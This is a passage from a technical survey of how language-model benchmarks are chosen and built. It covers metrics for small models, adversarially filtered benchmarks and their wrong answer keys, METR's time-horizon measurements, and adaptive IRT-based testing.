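SocialIQA is a reasonable choice for models with 1.5 billion parameters, but Minerva MATH is a better one at 13 billion, where SocialIQA is a poor choice. Minerva MATH is a poor choice at the smaller size. The individual figures are rough because the groups of models are small.

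### Measured gains from bits-per-byte

A task that is too hard for small models may become usable with a different metric. Heineman and colleagues compared each task's usual metric with bits-per-byte, which measures the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. The ratios in the table are for models with 1 billion parameters. Decision accuracy measures how well results from models with 150 million parameters predict the ranking of those larger models.

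| Task | Ratio, usual metric | Ratio, bits-per-byte | Decision accuracy, usual metric (%) | Decision accuracy, bits-per-byte (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minerva MATH | 1.9 | 88.6 | 51.0 | 90.0 |
| GSM8K | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46.0 | 76.7 |
| MBPP (short programming problems) | 2.0 | 41.8 | 68.3 | 95.3 |
| HellaSwag | 11.8 | 14.9 | 74.3 | 95.3 |
| ARC Easy | 21.0 | 64.6 | 93.0 | 93.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 5.5 | 41.9 | 68.7 | 65.7 |

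Bits-per-byte improved decision accuracy on 90% of the benchmarks. The gains were largest on maths and code, where small models rarely produce a correct answer. But a higher ratio doesn't guarantee better decisions. On CommonsenseQA, the ratio rose almost eightfold and decision accuracy fell slightly.

Heineman and colleagues define decision accuracy with the same metric at both model sizes, so 90% on Minerva MATH means that small models' bits-per-byte predicts larger models' bits-per-byte, but not necessarily how many problems the larger models will solve. Magnusson and colleagues tested whether the probability of the correct answer in small models predicts the usual score at 1 billion parameters. For two code tasks, decision accuracy rose from near 50% to about 80%. For two maths tasks, it stayed near 50% and passed 80% only when they also used answer probability for the larger models.

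Bits-per-byte may still be a good guide to maths ability. Models with 1 billion parameters solve so few of these problems that their ranking on them may be mostly luck, which no metric could predict. A developer who uses bits-per-byte for maths assumes that it will match problem-solving in models larger than any in the study.

Answer probability is also most useful far below the target size. In DataDecide it was at least as good as any other metric at most small sizes, but accuracy tended to overtake it once the small models used more than about a tenth of the target computation. At small sizes, the total probability of all the options predicted about as well as the probability of the right one. Magnusson and colleagues suggest that this total may show how much text from the task's subject area a model has seen. That exposure can be a good reason to prefer one corpus to another, but it isn't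 evidence that the model knows the answers.

### Removing noisy parts of a task

Some tasks have informative and uninformative parts. Heineman and colleagues calculated the signal-to-noise ratio for each of MMLU's 57 subjects, then built a subset by adding subjects from the highest ratio down. A subset of 16 subjects had a higher ratio than the full test, and its decision accuracy was 2.6 points higher. On AutoBencher, a large set of questions written by a language model, six subtasks had decision accuracy 5 points higher than the whole set.

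They seem to have chosen and tested these subsets on the same models, so the gains may be smaller for new corpora. They also suggest that a low ratio may indicate faulty questions. Gema and colleagues had found errors in at least 5% of the questions in 20 MMLU subjects, and ten of these subjects were among the 20 with the lowest ratios. We would expect about seven if errors and ratios were unrelated, so the evidence for a connection is weak.

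More questions do not always improve decision accuracy. A random sample of 1,000 ARC Easy questions gave higher decision accuracy than all of MMLU, which has more than ten times as many questions. Averaging each model's score over its last few checkpoints also reduces noise, and it takes fewer resources than adding questions. Heineman and colleagues averaged scores this way for both the small and the large models, which raised decision accuracy for the 30-task average by 2.4 points.

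### The E2LM competition

Scientific knowledge is especially hard to measure early in training. *NeurIPS 2025 E2LM Competition* (Yagoubi, Dahou and colleagues, 2025) invited teams to design tests of it for models with 0.5, 1 and 3 billion parameters. Each size had a deeper and a wider version. Participants received checkpoints up to 200 billion training tokens, and the organisers kept later ones, up to a trillion tokens, for scoring.

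The total score was 0.5 × signal quality + 0.1 × ranking consistency + 0.4 × scientific compliance.

- Signal quality is the average of two numbers: the Spearman correlation between training step and score, and the average strength of the correlation between scores at different checkpoints of the same run. It rewards smooth, rising curves.
- Ranking consistency is the share of later checkpoints at which the leading design is the one that led on average between 100 and 200 billion tokens.
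- Scientific compliance is the normalised gap between a model trained on scientific and educational text and one trained on ordinary web pages.

| Existing task | Signal quality | Ranking consistency | Scientific compliance | Total (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0 | 59.0 |
| ARC Easy | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.39 | 65.5 |
| MMLU-var | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.38 | 71.7 |

HellaSwag had the smoothest curves and the most stable rankings, but its scores were about the same for both kinds of training text. A developer who used it to choose data for a science model would have missed the relevant difference between them. Compliance therefore adds a check, missing from the FineTasks criteria, that the task responds to the ability in question.

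MMLU-var, the organisers' baseline, is a cloze version of MMLU. On ordinary MMLU, nearly all the models stayed around 25%, and only the wider 3-billion-parameter model scored clearly higher, after about 180 billion tokens. On MMLU-var, the same models' scores differed by size and design throughout training. The models had been learning scientific facts all along but couldn't yet compare lettered options, as Gu and colleagues and Qian and colleagues also found. Training on scientific text also raised MMLU-var scores well above those of the web-trained model, so the higher scores can't just reflect general fluency.

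TII's *NeurIPS 2025 E2LMC* (2026), a retrospective from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, describes the solutions of three winning teams. The highest total it reports is 0.801, from Team Morai, which started from MMLU-var and made two changes. The first was a new metric:

ln P(correct answer) − average of ln P(wrong answer).

If a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.02 and each wrong answer 0.01, the metric is 0.7. If a second model also gives the correct answer 0.02 but each wrong answer only 0.001, the metric is 3.0. Bits-per-byte would be the same for both models, although the second is much better at telling correct answers from plausible wrong ones.

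For the second change, the team measured how much the probability of each question's correct answer rose between the first and last checkpoints, averaged over six models, and kept the half with the largest increases. This filter removed questions that were too easy or too hard to show any learning, and it tended to remove questions with long answers.

The new metric alone scored 0.72, about the same as the baseline, and adding the filter raised the score to 0.801. Compliance, which has a weight of 0.4, rose from 0.4 to 0.6, and this accounts for the whole improvement. The compliance gain is more convincing than a gain in signal quality would have been. When questions are chosen because certain models improved on them, those models' curves will rise almost automatically, but the organisers had kept the web-trained model hidden.

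Another winning team, Shaikespear, tried replacing accuracy with the average log-probability of the correct answer on MMLU-Pro. The total score fell from 0.75 to 0.63, and the compliance score from 0.54 to 0.37. The models were larger than most of those in DataDecide, and the competition penalised metrics that rise with general fluency, which may explain why this result differs from the gains from bits-per-byte. Together, the results suggest using bits-per-byte when models are too weak to choose the correct answer, and a metric that compares the correct answer with the wrong options once they sometimes can.

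The competition gave only a tenth of the weight to ranking consistency, the criterion closest to a developer's purpose. MMLU-var scored 0.84 on this criterion, which means that the design that led early also led at about 84% of later checkpoints, compared with 50% expected by chance. TII reports that early rankings on MMLU-var and ARC Easy mostly stayed the same until a trillion tokens, but not in every configuration.

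### Proxy metrics from worked solutions

Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, extend the idea of scoring the correct answer to whole solutions. A small model that can't solve a problem may still be able to follow someone else's solution. They give the model a problem with a solution by an expert, which can be a person or a stronger model, and record how well it predicts each token of the solution. A proxy metric is then a weighted average over the tokens,

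proxy = Σ wₜmₜ / Σ wₜ,

where mₜ measures the prediction of token t and wₜ is its weight. For example, mₜ can be 1 if the expert's token is among the model's five most likely tokens and 0 otherwise, and wₜ can be how common that token is. Ten measures and eight weightings give 80 proxies, and the model only has to read each solution once.

Patel and colleagues tested the proxies on the 25 DataDecide corpora, with solutions from Llama 3.3 70B. The example above, known as frequency-weighted top-5 accuracy, performed best, with a decision accuracy above 85% using about a hundred-thousandth of the target computation. Ordinary accuracy on the tasks needed more than a tenth of the target computation to do as well.

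However, they chose the best of the 80 proxies by its results on these same corpora, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new ones. They saw such a drop when they used proxies to rank 18 finished models on six hard reasoning benchmarks. The best single proxy had an average rank correlation of 0.62 with the true scores when they chose it with all the scores known, but 0.54 when they chose it using other benchmarks. A trained combination of all 80 reached 0.81 on benchmarks held out from training, compared with 0.36 for the model's loss on ordinary web text.

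Proxies can also predict a model's accuracy at the end of a training run. Patel and colleagues used the first 80,000 training steps of one 7-billion-parameter model to predict its accuracy on ten tasks at 1.4 million steps. The average error was 2.4 points, compared with 5.9 for predictions from loss and 5.5 for predictions from computation. The proxies were the most accurate on only five of the ten tasks. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, they missed by 6.9 points, while the prediction from computation was almost exact. Patel and colleagues have not yet tested whether proxies can choose training data for hard reasoning tasks.

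### A procedure for selecting tasks

A developer could combine these methods as follows.

1. Train one small model on each of at least five corpora, and repeat one of them with several random seeds. The public DataDecide models are a cheaper substitute.
2. Test every candidate task at ten or more evenly spaced checkpoints, with multiple-choice tasks in the cloze formulation. Record the usual score, the bits-per-byte of the correct answer and the probabilities of the wrong options.
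3. Drop any combination of task and metric whose average Spearman correlation with training step is below 0.5, after reversing the sign for bits-per-byte, where lower is better.
4. For accuracy, require the best model to beat the score expected from the best of that many guessers. Bits-per-byte has no chance level, so for multiple-choice tasks check that the correct answers gain more probability than the wrong ones.
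5. Calculate the signal-to-noise ratio of each remaining task, and of its subtasks if it has many. Choose the highest ratios separately within each ability and answer format, because a single list could leave out maths or free-text answers altogether.
6. Check that the models' ranking is stable over the second half of training, averaging neighbouring checkpoints to reduce noise.
7. Include a pair of models that should differ in the ability of interest, such as one trained on scientific text and one on web pages, and drop tasks that can't tell them apart.
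8. Measure decision accuracy on corpora that played no part in the selection, using the largest models available.

Passing the first seven steps doesn't prove that an early ranking will last. Suppose a model trained on corpus A scores 40% after 30 billion tokens and gains 2 points each time the training text doubles, while one trained on corpus B scores 36% but gains 3 points per doubling. A leads at 30, 60, 120 and 240 billion tokens, so Kendall's tau between neighbouring checkpoints is 1. The two are level at 480 billion, and B leads after that. Magnusson and colleagues often saw such crossings in their data, although they were hard to distinguish from noise.

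Step 8 can detect crossings only up to the size of the largest models tested, which was 1 billion parameters in DataDecide and 3 billion in the competition. When the leading corpora are close, or the second-best one is improving faster, it is safest to train larger models on both before choosing one.

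## Building harder tasks for the strongest models

Most existing tasks are too easy for the strongest models. Benchmark builders usually respond by collecting a large pool of questions, testing current models on them and keeping those the models get wrong. This guarantees low scores at first, but the scores often rise soon afterward. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* describes a continuous need for harder replacements.

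### Rules for deciding what is hard enough

The table compares five versions of this recipe. The scores are accuracies.

| Benchmark | Rule | Early score (%) | Later score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Replace wrong endings that a classifier can spot | 47.3 (BERT-Large, 2019) | 95.3 (GPT-4, 2023) |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Keep tasks on which no model beats the average human rater | 56.6 (Codex, 2022) | Over 90 (best models, early 2025) |
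| GPQA Diamond | Keep questions that experts get right and most skilled non-experts get wrong | 39 (GPT-4, 2023) | 91.3 (Claude Opus 4.6, 2026) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Keep questions that leading models fail | 8.0 (o1, 2025) | 47.3 on physics only (GPT-5.6 Sol, 2026) |
| BIG-Bench Extra Hard | Rewrite tasks until two reference models score below 70% | 54.2 (o3-mini, 2025) | 74.4 (Gemma 4 31B, 2026) |

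Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) built HellaSwag by adversarial filtering, which makes a question harder by changing its wrong options. A language model wrote many false endings for each everyday situation. The team trained a classifier on part of the data to recognise machine-written endings, then replaced those it easily spotted in the rest of the data. They repeated this with new splits until the classifier's accuracy stopped falling. People still scored above 95%. But filtering against one classifier left clues that later models could use, which may explain why Llama 2 70B did so well from the endings alone.

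AFLite, a related method that Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) introduced with the pronoun task WinoGrande, deletes whole items. It turns each item into a list of numbers, trains many simple classifiers on random samples of the items, and removes those that the classifiers usually get right without having trained on them. The reasoning is that an item this easy to predict probably contains a superficial clue. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020) report in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* that filtering SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, lowered a strong model's accuracy from 92% to 62%.

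BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) consists of whole tasks selected from BIG-bench. According to *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023), the builders first dropped tasks with more than three subtasks, fewer than 103 examples, no human scores, or a metric other than exact match or multiple choice. They then dropped every task on which the best reported model beat the average human rater, which left 23 tasks.

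Those model scores came from prompts that asked for the answer directly, which accounted for much of the tasks' difficulty. When Suzgun, Scales and colleagues (2022), who assembled BBH, added worked reasoning to the few-shot examples, OpenAI's Codex rose from 56.6% to 73.9% and beat the average rater on 17 of the 23 tasks.

GPQA uses people's answers to select difficult four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Rein, Hou and colleagues (2023) gave each question to two experts in its field and three skilled non-experts. The non-experts could search the web and spent more than half an hour per question on average. Across the full pool, experts got 65% right and non-experts 34%. The Diamond subset contains 198 questions that both experts but at most one non-expert answered correctly, with some allowance for mistakes an expert later recognised. Non-experts averaged about 22% on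 this subset, which is below the 25% expected from guessing only because the selection removed questions that more than one non-expert got right.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (HLE; Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) first filtered submitted questions by testing them on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, plus two more models if the question had no image. A short-answer question passed only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could pass even if one model got it right, since that model might have guessed. Human experts then reviewed the questions that passed.

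The allowance for guessing matters a good deal. Suppose six models guess independently on five-option questions that none of them can answer. All six will be wrong on only 26% of the questions, so a rule with no allowance would throw out most of them. A rule that allows one correct answer would keep 66%.

Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025) created *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (BBEH) by replacing each task in BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) with a harder one. Eight BBH tasks had only two possible answers, so random guessing scored high on the benchmark. Some tasks also had shortcuts. In the BBH shapes task, for example, three line commands always meant a triangle. They revised each new task until both Gemini 1.5 Flash and an early Gemini reasoning model scored below 70%.

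Making a task longer did not always make it harder. Kazemi and colleagues first added clauses to the expressions in a true-or-false evaluation task, but the reference model solved expressions of any length by writing a line of Python. They then replaced some of the "True" and "False" values with sentences such as "The capital of Canada is Ottawa", which Python cannot evaluate.

A cut-off of 70% leaves room for scores to rise or fall, unlike a rule that removes everything the models can do. But the tasks are still too hard for small models. *ReSyn* (2026) found that an ordinary model of about 7 billion parameters significantly beat a chance baseline on only 9 of the 23 tasks. Some larger models scored below chance because they ran out of space before giving an answer, so part of the difficulty comes from the length of the response.

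A low score also doesn't guarantee that a task can separate models. On BBEH's causal reasoning task, where guessing scores 38%, GPT-4o, o3-mini, DeepSeek R1 and a much smaller model trained to imitate R1 all scored between 54.0% and 54.5%. Their scores may be so close because the models share a weakness or because the answer key is debatable.

### How the filter collects wrong answer keys

A model that answers correctly will fail a question whose key is wrong, so the filter will keep that question. Let e be the share of items with a wrong key, s the share of sound items that the filtering models solve, and m the share of miskeyed items that the filter marks as failures. The share of kept items with a wrong key is

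em / [em + (1 − e)(1 − s)].

Suppose a pool has 1,000 items, 50 of them miskeyed. If models solve 90% of the sound items, the filter keeps 95 of those. If it marks models wrong on 95% of the miskeyed items, it keeps about 48 of them too. A third of the new benchmark then has wrong keys, although only 5% of the pool did. The problem gets worse as models improve:

| Sound items that models solve | Items kept per 1,000 | Kept items with a wrong key |
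|---|---|---|
| 50% | 523 | 9% |
| 90% | 143 | 33% |
| 99% | 57 | 83% |

HLE's builders logged more than 70,000 attempts to submit a question, and the models failed about 13,000 of them. If 5% of the attempts had wrong answer keys, and the models failed to match 95% of those keys, about a quarter of the 13,000 would have had wrong keys before human review. This estimate is rough because contributors could revise a question and try again, and nobody knows the true error rate. A $500,000 prize pool for questions that models failed also gave contributors little reason to doubt a key that no model matched.

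Human review can correct this only if the reviewers check the answers. Phan and colleagues did not expect reviewers to verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes. They later recruited experts to audit samples of 200 questions, let the original contributors respond, and estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the public set. A sample of that size gives a 95% interval of about 5 points either side. The estimate was 18% for biology, chemistry and health.

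FutureHouse, an outside research organisation, checked HLE's biology and chemistry questions in 2025 and concluded that published evidence contradicted about 29% of the answers. Phan and colleagues attribute much of the gap between this figure and their own 18% to method. Theirs would have been 25% if one dissenting reviewer had been enough to flag a question. Some questions also rest on contributors' unpublished laboratory experience, which a literature search can't confirm. That is a fair defence of individual questions, but if nobody else can check an answer, an evaluator can't tell whether it is correct. The physicists' review described earlier also suggests that faults made HLE look considerably harder than it was.

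OpenAI found the same effect in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems on which automatic tests check whether a model's fix works. Developers had already screened the set in 2024. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently over 64 runs. At least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set) had material faults in their tests or descriptions. Some tests required a particular function name that the description never mentioned. The faulty problems were concentrated among the ones that looked hardest. OpenAI also found that leading models could reproduce some of the original fixes from memory, and it stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

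GPQA's rule instead lowers the share of miskeyed questions. Suppose each expert independently gives the keyed answer to 70% of sound questions and 10% of miskeyed ones. Requiring both experts to match the key keeps 49% of the sound questions and 1% of the miskeyed ones, so a 5% miskeying rate falls to about 0.1%. Real experts can share a misconception, so the actual improvement will be smaller. The rule also discards sound questions, which leaves Diamond with only 198. At 90% accuracy, that gives a margin of error of about ±4 percentage points.

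BBH and BBEH are less affected by wrong answer keys because they select or rewrite whole tasks. A few wrong keys hardly affect whether a task is selected, and a program can generate the answers to many BBEH tasks. In BBH, wrong keys also lower the human score that models have to beat.

### Retests and bad luck

The filter also keeps questions that a model failed by bad luck. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of correctly answering each question in one half of a pool and a 10% chance in the other half. The model tries each question once, and the builder keeps the ones it fails, so its score on them is zero by definition. On a second attempt, the same model will get about 18% of them right.

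The models that screened HLE did not score zero on the finished benchmark. GPT-4o got 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 4.6% and o1 8.0%. Phan and colleagues attribute these scores to randomness in the models' answers and warn that small changes near zero are not strong evidence of progress. The screening models' scores are the right baseline for later models, so a new model that scores 5% may be no better than the ones that screened the questions.

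Running each filtering model several times reduces the effect of luck. In the example above, keeping only items that the model fails in all four runs lowers the retest score from 18% to 10%, which is the model's true success rate on the hard half. But this worsens the problem with answer keys, because repeated attempts remove sound items and leave most miskeyed ones. If 5% of the items in the pool have wrong keys that the model never matches, those items' share of the kept set rises from 9.5% to 13.8%.

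### Unequal treatment of the filtering models

Suppose models A and B each get 80 of 100 items right and share 10 of their 20 failures. If the builder keeps only the items that A failed, A scores 0% on the new benchmark and B scores 50%, although they are equally good. Filtering with both models removes that difference, but it puts both at a disadvantage against an equally good third model that makes different mistakes.

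Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tested this with an adapted version of AFLite and 18 different filtering models. Stronger filtering models produced harder test sets, but the ranking of models was unstable and depended heavily on which model did the filtering. Filtering also tended to keep items on which human annotators disagreed, so comparisons relied on the most debatable labels. In smaller experiments on data that people had written to fool a particular model, that model again lost more performance than the others.

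Kazemi and colleagues acknowledge that BBEH may not allow a fair comparison between its reference models and others. They expect the problem to go away when newer versions of the reference models appear. The newer versions will help only if they don't share the old ones' weaknesses, but successive models from one developer are often similar.

### The argument over adversarial data

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, argue against choosing evaluation data because models fail on it. A benchmark needs to represent the ability it is meant to test, they argue, and filtering out examples that current models get right can remove whatever part of that ability those models have already mastered. A later model could lose that part without scoring lower. Filtering also rewards models for being different from the model used as the filter,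 whether or not they are better. In their view, a benchmark should instead have a valid design, reliable labels, enough items to detect small differences, and some way of discouraging harmful social bias, none of which is guaranteed by current models doing badly.

The argument for adversarial data is that a high score on a fixed test can mean little. Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) point out that models had matched human scores on popular benchmarks but still failed on simple examples that people made up. They created Dynabench, a platform where people write questions to fool a current model and other people check that the questions are fair. Each round targets newer models, so the test does not stay fixed long enough to saturate. Kiela and colleagues concede that nobody can include future models in the process, and suggest targeting several different models at once to reduce the resulting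 bias.

The two positions conflict less when the evaluation has a clear purpose. Someone who wants to know where a model fails should look for failures, and it doesn't matter that the search was tailored to that model. For ranking models, Bowman and Dahl have the better argument, and Phang and colleagues' results support it. A practical compromise is to choose questions by criteria that do not involve models, and to use model scores only to check that the finished set is not saturated.

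### Time horizons

Another way to avoid filtering is to cover a wide range of difficulty and find the point at which a model's success rate falls to half. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, does this with tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the measure of difficulty. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a logistic curve, which one can write as

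p = logistic(β · log₂(h / t)),

where t is the human time for the task, β is the steepness of the curve and h is the model's 50% time horizon. If h is 4 hours and β is 0.6, the model has a 77% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 23% chance of completing a 16-hour one. Its 80% time horizon is about 48 minutes. The horizon describes the difficulty of tasks, not how long the model works. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

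This is the two-parameter model from item response theory, with the logarithm of human time in place of an estimated difficulty. Because difficulty is based on human times, adding a new model doesn't change it, and no model is disadvantaged by having been used to build the test. Tasks that span a wide range of difficulty can also measure successive models for years. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found that horizons had doubled about every 196 days since 2019.

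However, how long a task takes people is only a rough guide to how hard it is for a model. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Human completion time is also an uneven scale of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty barely changed between 2 and 30 minutes but rose almost linearly elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

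The human times are uncertain too, though METR originally treated them as exact. When ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for this uncertainty in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons themselves by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Claims about how fast horizons are growing are therefore safer than claims that a particular model has reached a horizon of, say, 12 hours.

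### When models outgrow the longest tasks

A time horizon is well measured only if the suite has enough tasks both shorter and longer than it. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most tasks in the original calculation took people 8 hours or less. Once a model completes nearly all of them, its 50% time horizon lies beyond most of the data, so the estimate depends on a few long tasks and the assumed shape of the curve.

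By early 2026, METR's task suite was nearly saturated, and many of its long tasks had guessed human times instead of measured ones (Cotra, 2026). Cotra, who works at METR, reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval covers 3.6 doublings, or about two years of progress at the long-run rate. In May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

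Longer tasks are the obvious solution, but they are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars, not including the cost of writing the tasks. If models' time horizons double every few months, the suite may also be out of date soon after it is finished.

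METR published a larger update in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) presents evidence that public models are quickly getting better at the skills used in AI research and development, and that these skills are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added tasks estimated to take people far longer than the originals, and some abilities were still improving exponentially. Longer tasks should again provide data on both sides of the 50% point, until models can complete most of them too.

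The update also included tasks whose results no program can check for quality. Newsroom America describes one task in which models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These tasks leave plenty of room for improvement, but they depend on human judges, which makes them slow to score and hard to repeat.

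## Choosing individual questions to suit each model

A fixed benchmark always includes questions that are too easy or too hard for a given model. An adaptive test avoids most of them by choosing each question based on the model's previous answers, as many computerised exams do for people. It needs no new questions, only earlier models' results on the existing ones.

### How an adaptive test works

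1. Collect the item-by-item results of many earlier models and fit the two-parameter model to them. Each item now has a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which stay fixed from here on.
2. Start the new model at an average ability, θ = 0.
3. Ask the unused item with the most Fisher information at the current estimate.
4. Mark the answer and re-estimate θ from all the answers so far.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the standard error is small enough or the budget runs out.

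Step 4 needs a starting assumption, because a model that has answered one item and got it right would otherwise have an infinite estimated ability. A common choice is that abilities are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The most probable ability then satisfies

θ = Σ a(u − p),

where u is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and p is the probability of a right answer at θ. The standard error is about 1 / √(1 + total information).

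Suppose the pool contains six items:

| Item | Difficulty b | Discrimination a |
|---|---|---|
| A | −1.0 | 2.0 |
| B | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| C | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| E | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| F | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The first four rounds might go like this:

| Round | Estimate before | Item asked | Its information | Answer | New estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | B | 1.00 | Right | 0.52 | 0.75 |
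| 2 | 0.52 | E | 0.80 | Right | 1.10 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 1.10 | F | 0.49 | Wrong | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 1.00 | C | 0.46 | Right | 1.13 | 0.55 |

In round 2, item D's difficulty matches the estimate almost exactly, but its information is only 0.16 because its discrimination is low. The wrong answer in round 3 barely lowers the estimate because the model had only a 14% chance of getting F right. Six items are far too few for a real test. With a large pool that always had an item matching the estimate with discrimination a = 2, eight more questions would bring the standard error down to 0.3.

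When each model gets questions at its own level, the evaluator has to report estimated ability instead of accuracy, because strong and weak models both get roughly half of their questions right. The evaluator also loses most of the benefit of comparing models on the same questions, since models of different ability answer different ones.

### Fluid Benchmarking

Hofmann and colleagues call their version of this procedure Fluid Benchmarking. They used the item parameters they had fitted to 102 models to evaluate six other models during training, on the same six benchmarks and at 61 to 94 checkpoints per model.

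They used two main measures of quality. Rank distance compares two benchmarks that test the same ability, such as ARC Challenge and MMLU. It is the gap between a model's estimated rank on one and its rank by accuracy on the other. Step-to-step variation is the total size of the changes between neighbouring checkpoints, upward or downward, divided by the net change over the run. A perfectly steady climb scores about 1. The table gives averages for 50 items per benchmark.

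| Items | Score | Rank distance | Step-to-step variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Accuracy | 15.2 | 19.1 |
| Random | Estimated ability | 11.1 | 15.7 |
| Adaptive | Estimated ability | 8.8 | 6.5 |

The middle row separates the effect of scoring by ability from that of choosing items adaptively. Rank distance fell by 6.4 places, 4.1 of them due to scoring by ability. Variation fell by 12.6 points, 9.2 of them due to adaptive choice. With 500 items, the three rank distances are close (9.1, 8.4 and 8.3), but adaptive choice still halves the variation, from 10.2 to 4.9.

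Adaptive choice also avoids most faulty questions. Hofmann and colleagues counted mislabelled MMLU questions using the errors that Gema and colleagues had marked. They found an average of 0.75 in a random set of 100 questions and 0.01 in an adaptive set of the same size. A wrong answer key usually lowers a question's discrimination, because strong models fail to match the key about as often as weak ones, and the procedure rarely picks questions with low discrimination.

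On HellaSwag, the method detected differences that accuracy no longer showed. Over the last 30% of one model's training, its accuracy on 500 randomly chosen items fluctuated around the same level, while its estimated ability on 500 adaptively chosen items kept rising.

The number of items can vary too. In one demonstration, the test stopped once the standard error was smaller than the average gap between neighbouring models on a public leaderboard. This took about 20 HellaSwag items early in training and more than 80 midway through.

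### Fixed subsets

A fixed subset is simpler to run, because the evaluator chooses a small set of items once and gives it to every model. *tinyBenchmarks* (Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024) reduced several benchmarks to 100 items each, or one in 140 for MMLU. It built on an earlier technique, anchor points, which groups items that the same models tend to get right and keeps one item from each group as its anchor point. If a group contains 5% of the benchmark, its anchor point counts for 5% of the estimated score.

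Grouping items directly by right and wrong answers worked less well for models specialised in fields such as code or biology. Maia Polo and colleagues therefore grouped items by their fitted IRT parameters. They also used the IRT model to predict the answers to the skipped items, and combined these predictions with the weighted score. For models not used in the fitting, the estimated accuracy was off by about 2 points on average.

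Metabench, another fixed selection, has 143 items per benchmark on average. Hofmann and colleagues compared all three methods with adaptive tests of the same length:

| Fixed subset | Items | Rank distance | Adaptive, same length | Variation | Adaptive, same length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor points | 50 | 15.2 | 8.8 | 19.1 | 6.5 |
| tinyBenchmarks | 100 | 9.8 | 8.7 | 30.5 | 6.1 |
| Metabench | 143 | 8.7 | 8.6 | 17.9 | 5.5 |

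Metabench predicts ranks on a second benchmark almost as well as an adaptive test, but its scores vary three times as much between checkpoints. The anchor-point figures are identical to those for 50 random items, so either grouping the items made no difference or one set of figures is wrong.

### Do small subsets make scores noisier?

An average error of 2 points is small enough for a rough idea of a model's accuracy, but too large for comparing two similar models. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) made this objection in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*. They trained ten models with 7 billion parameters that differed only in their random starting values. On HellaSwag, the standard deviation of their scores was 0.2 points with the full benchmark and 2.1 with the 100 items from *tinyBenchmarks*. Across 70 models of many kinds, the small sets reversed the order of up to 12%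 of pairs, and reversals were more common among the better models.

Any set of 100 items would be noisier than a full benchmark, though. If random starting values affect each item independently, cutting a benchmark from N items to 100 multiplies the standard deviation by √(N/100). The table compares this prediction with the measured values.

| Benchmark | Full benchmark | Predicted for any 100 items | Measured with *tinyBenchmarks* |
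|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.21 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| ARC Challenge | 0.80 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| GSM8K | 0.41 | 1.5 | 1.2 |

So these results mainly show the drawback of using few items, however they are chosen. The comparison by Hofmann and colleagues is stronger evidence against *tinyBenchmarks* in particular, because they measured a step-to-step variation of 30.5 for it, well above the 19.8 for 100 random items.

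Hofmann and colleagues reply that the problem comes from giving every model the same items, not from IRT. Their figure of 6.1 for 100 adaptive items supports this, but it measures variation between checkpoints of one run, whereas Madaan and colleagues measured variation between runs. Heineman and colleagues found that tasks with more of one kind of variation tend to have more of the other, so adaptive testing probably reduces both, though comparing the two papers' figures doesn't test this.

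### Items that no earlier model solved

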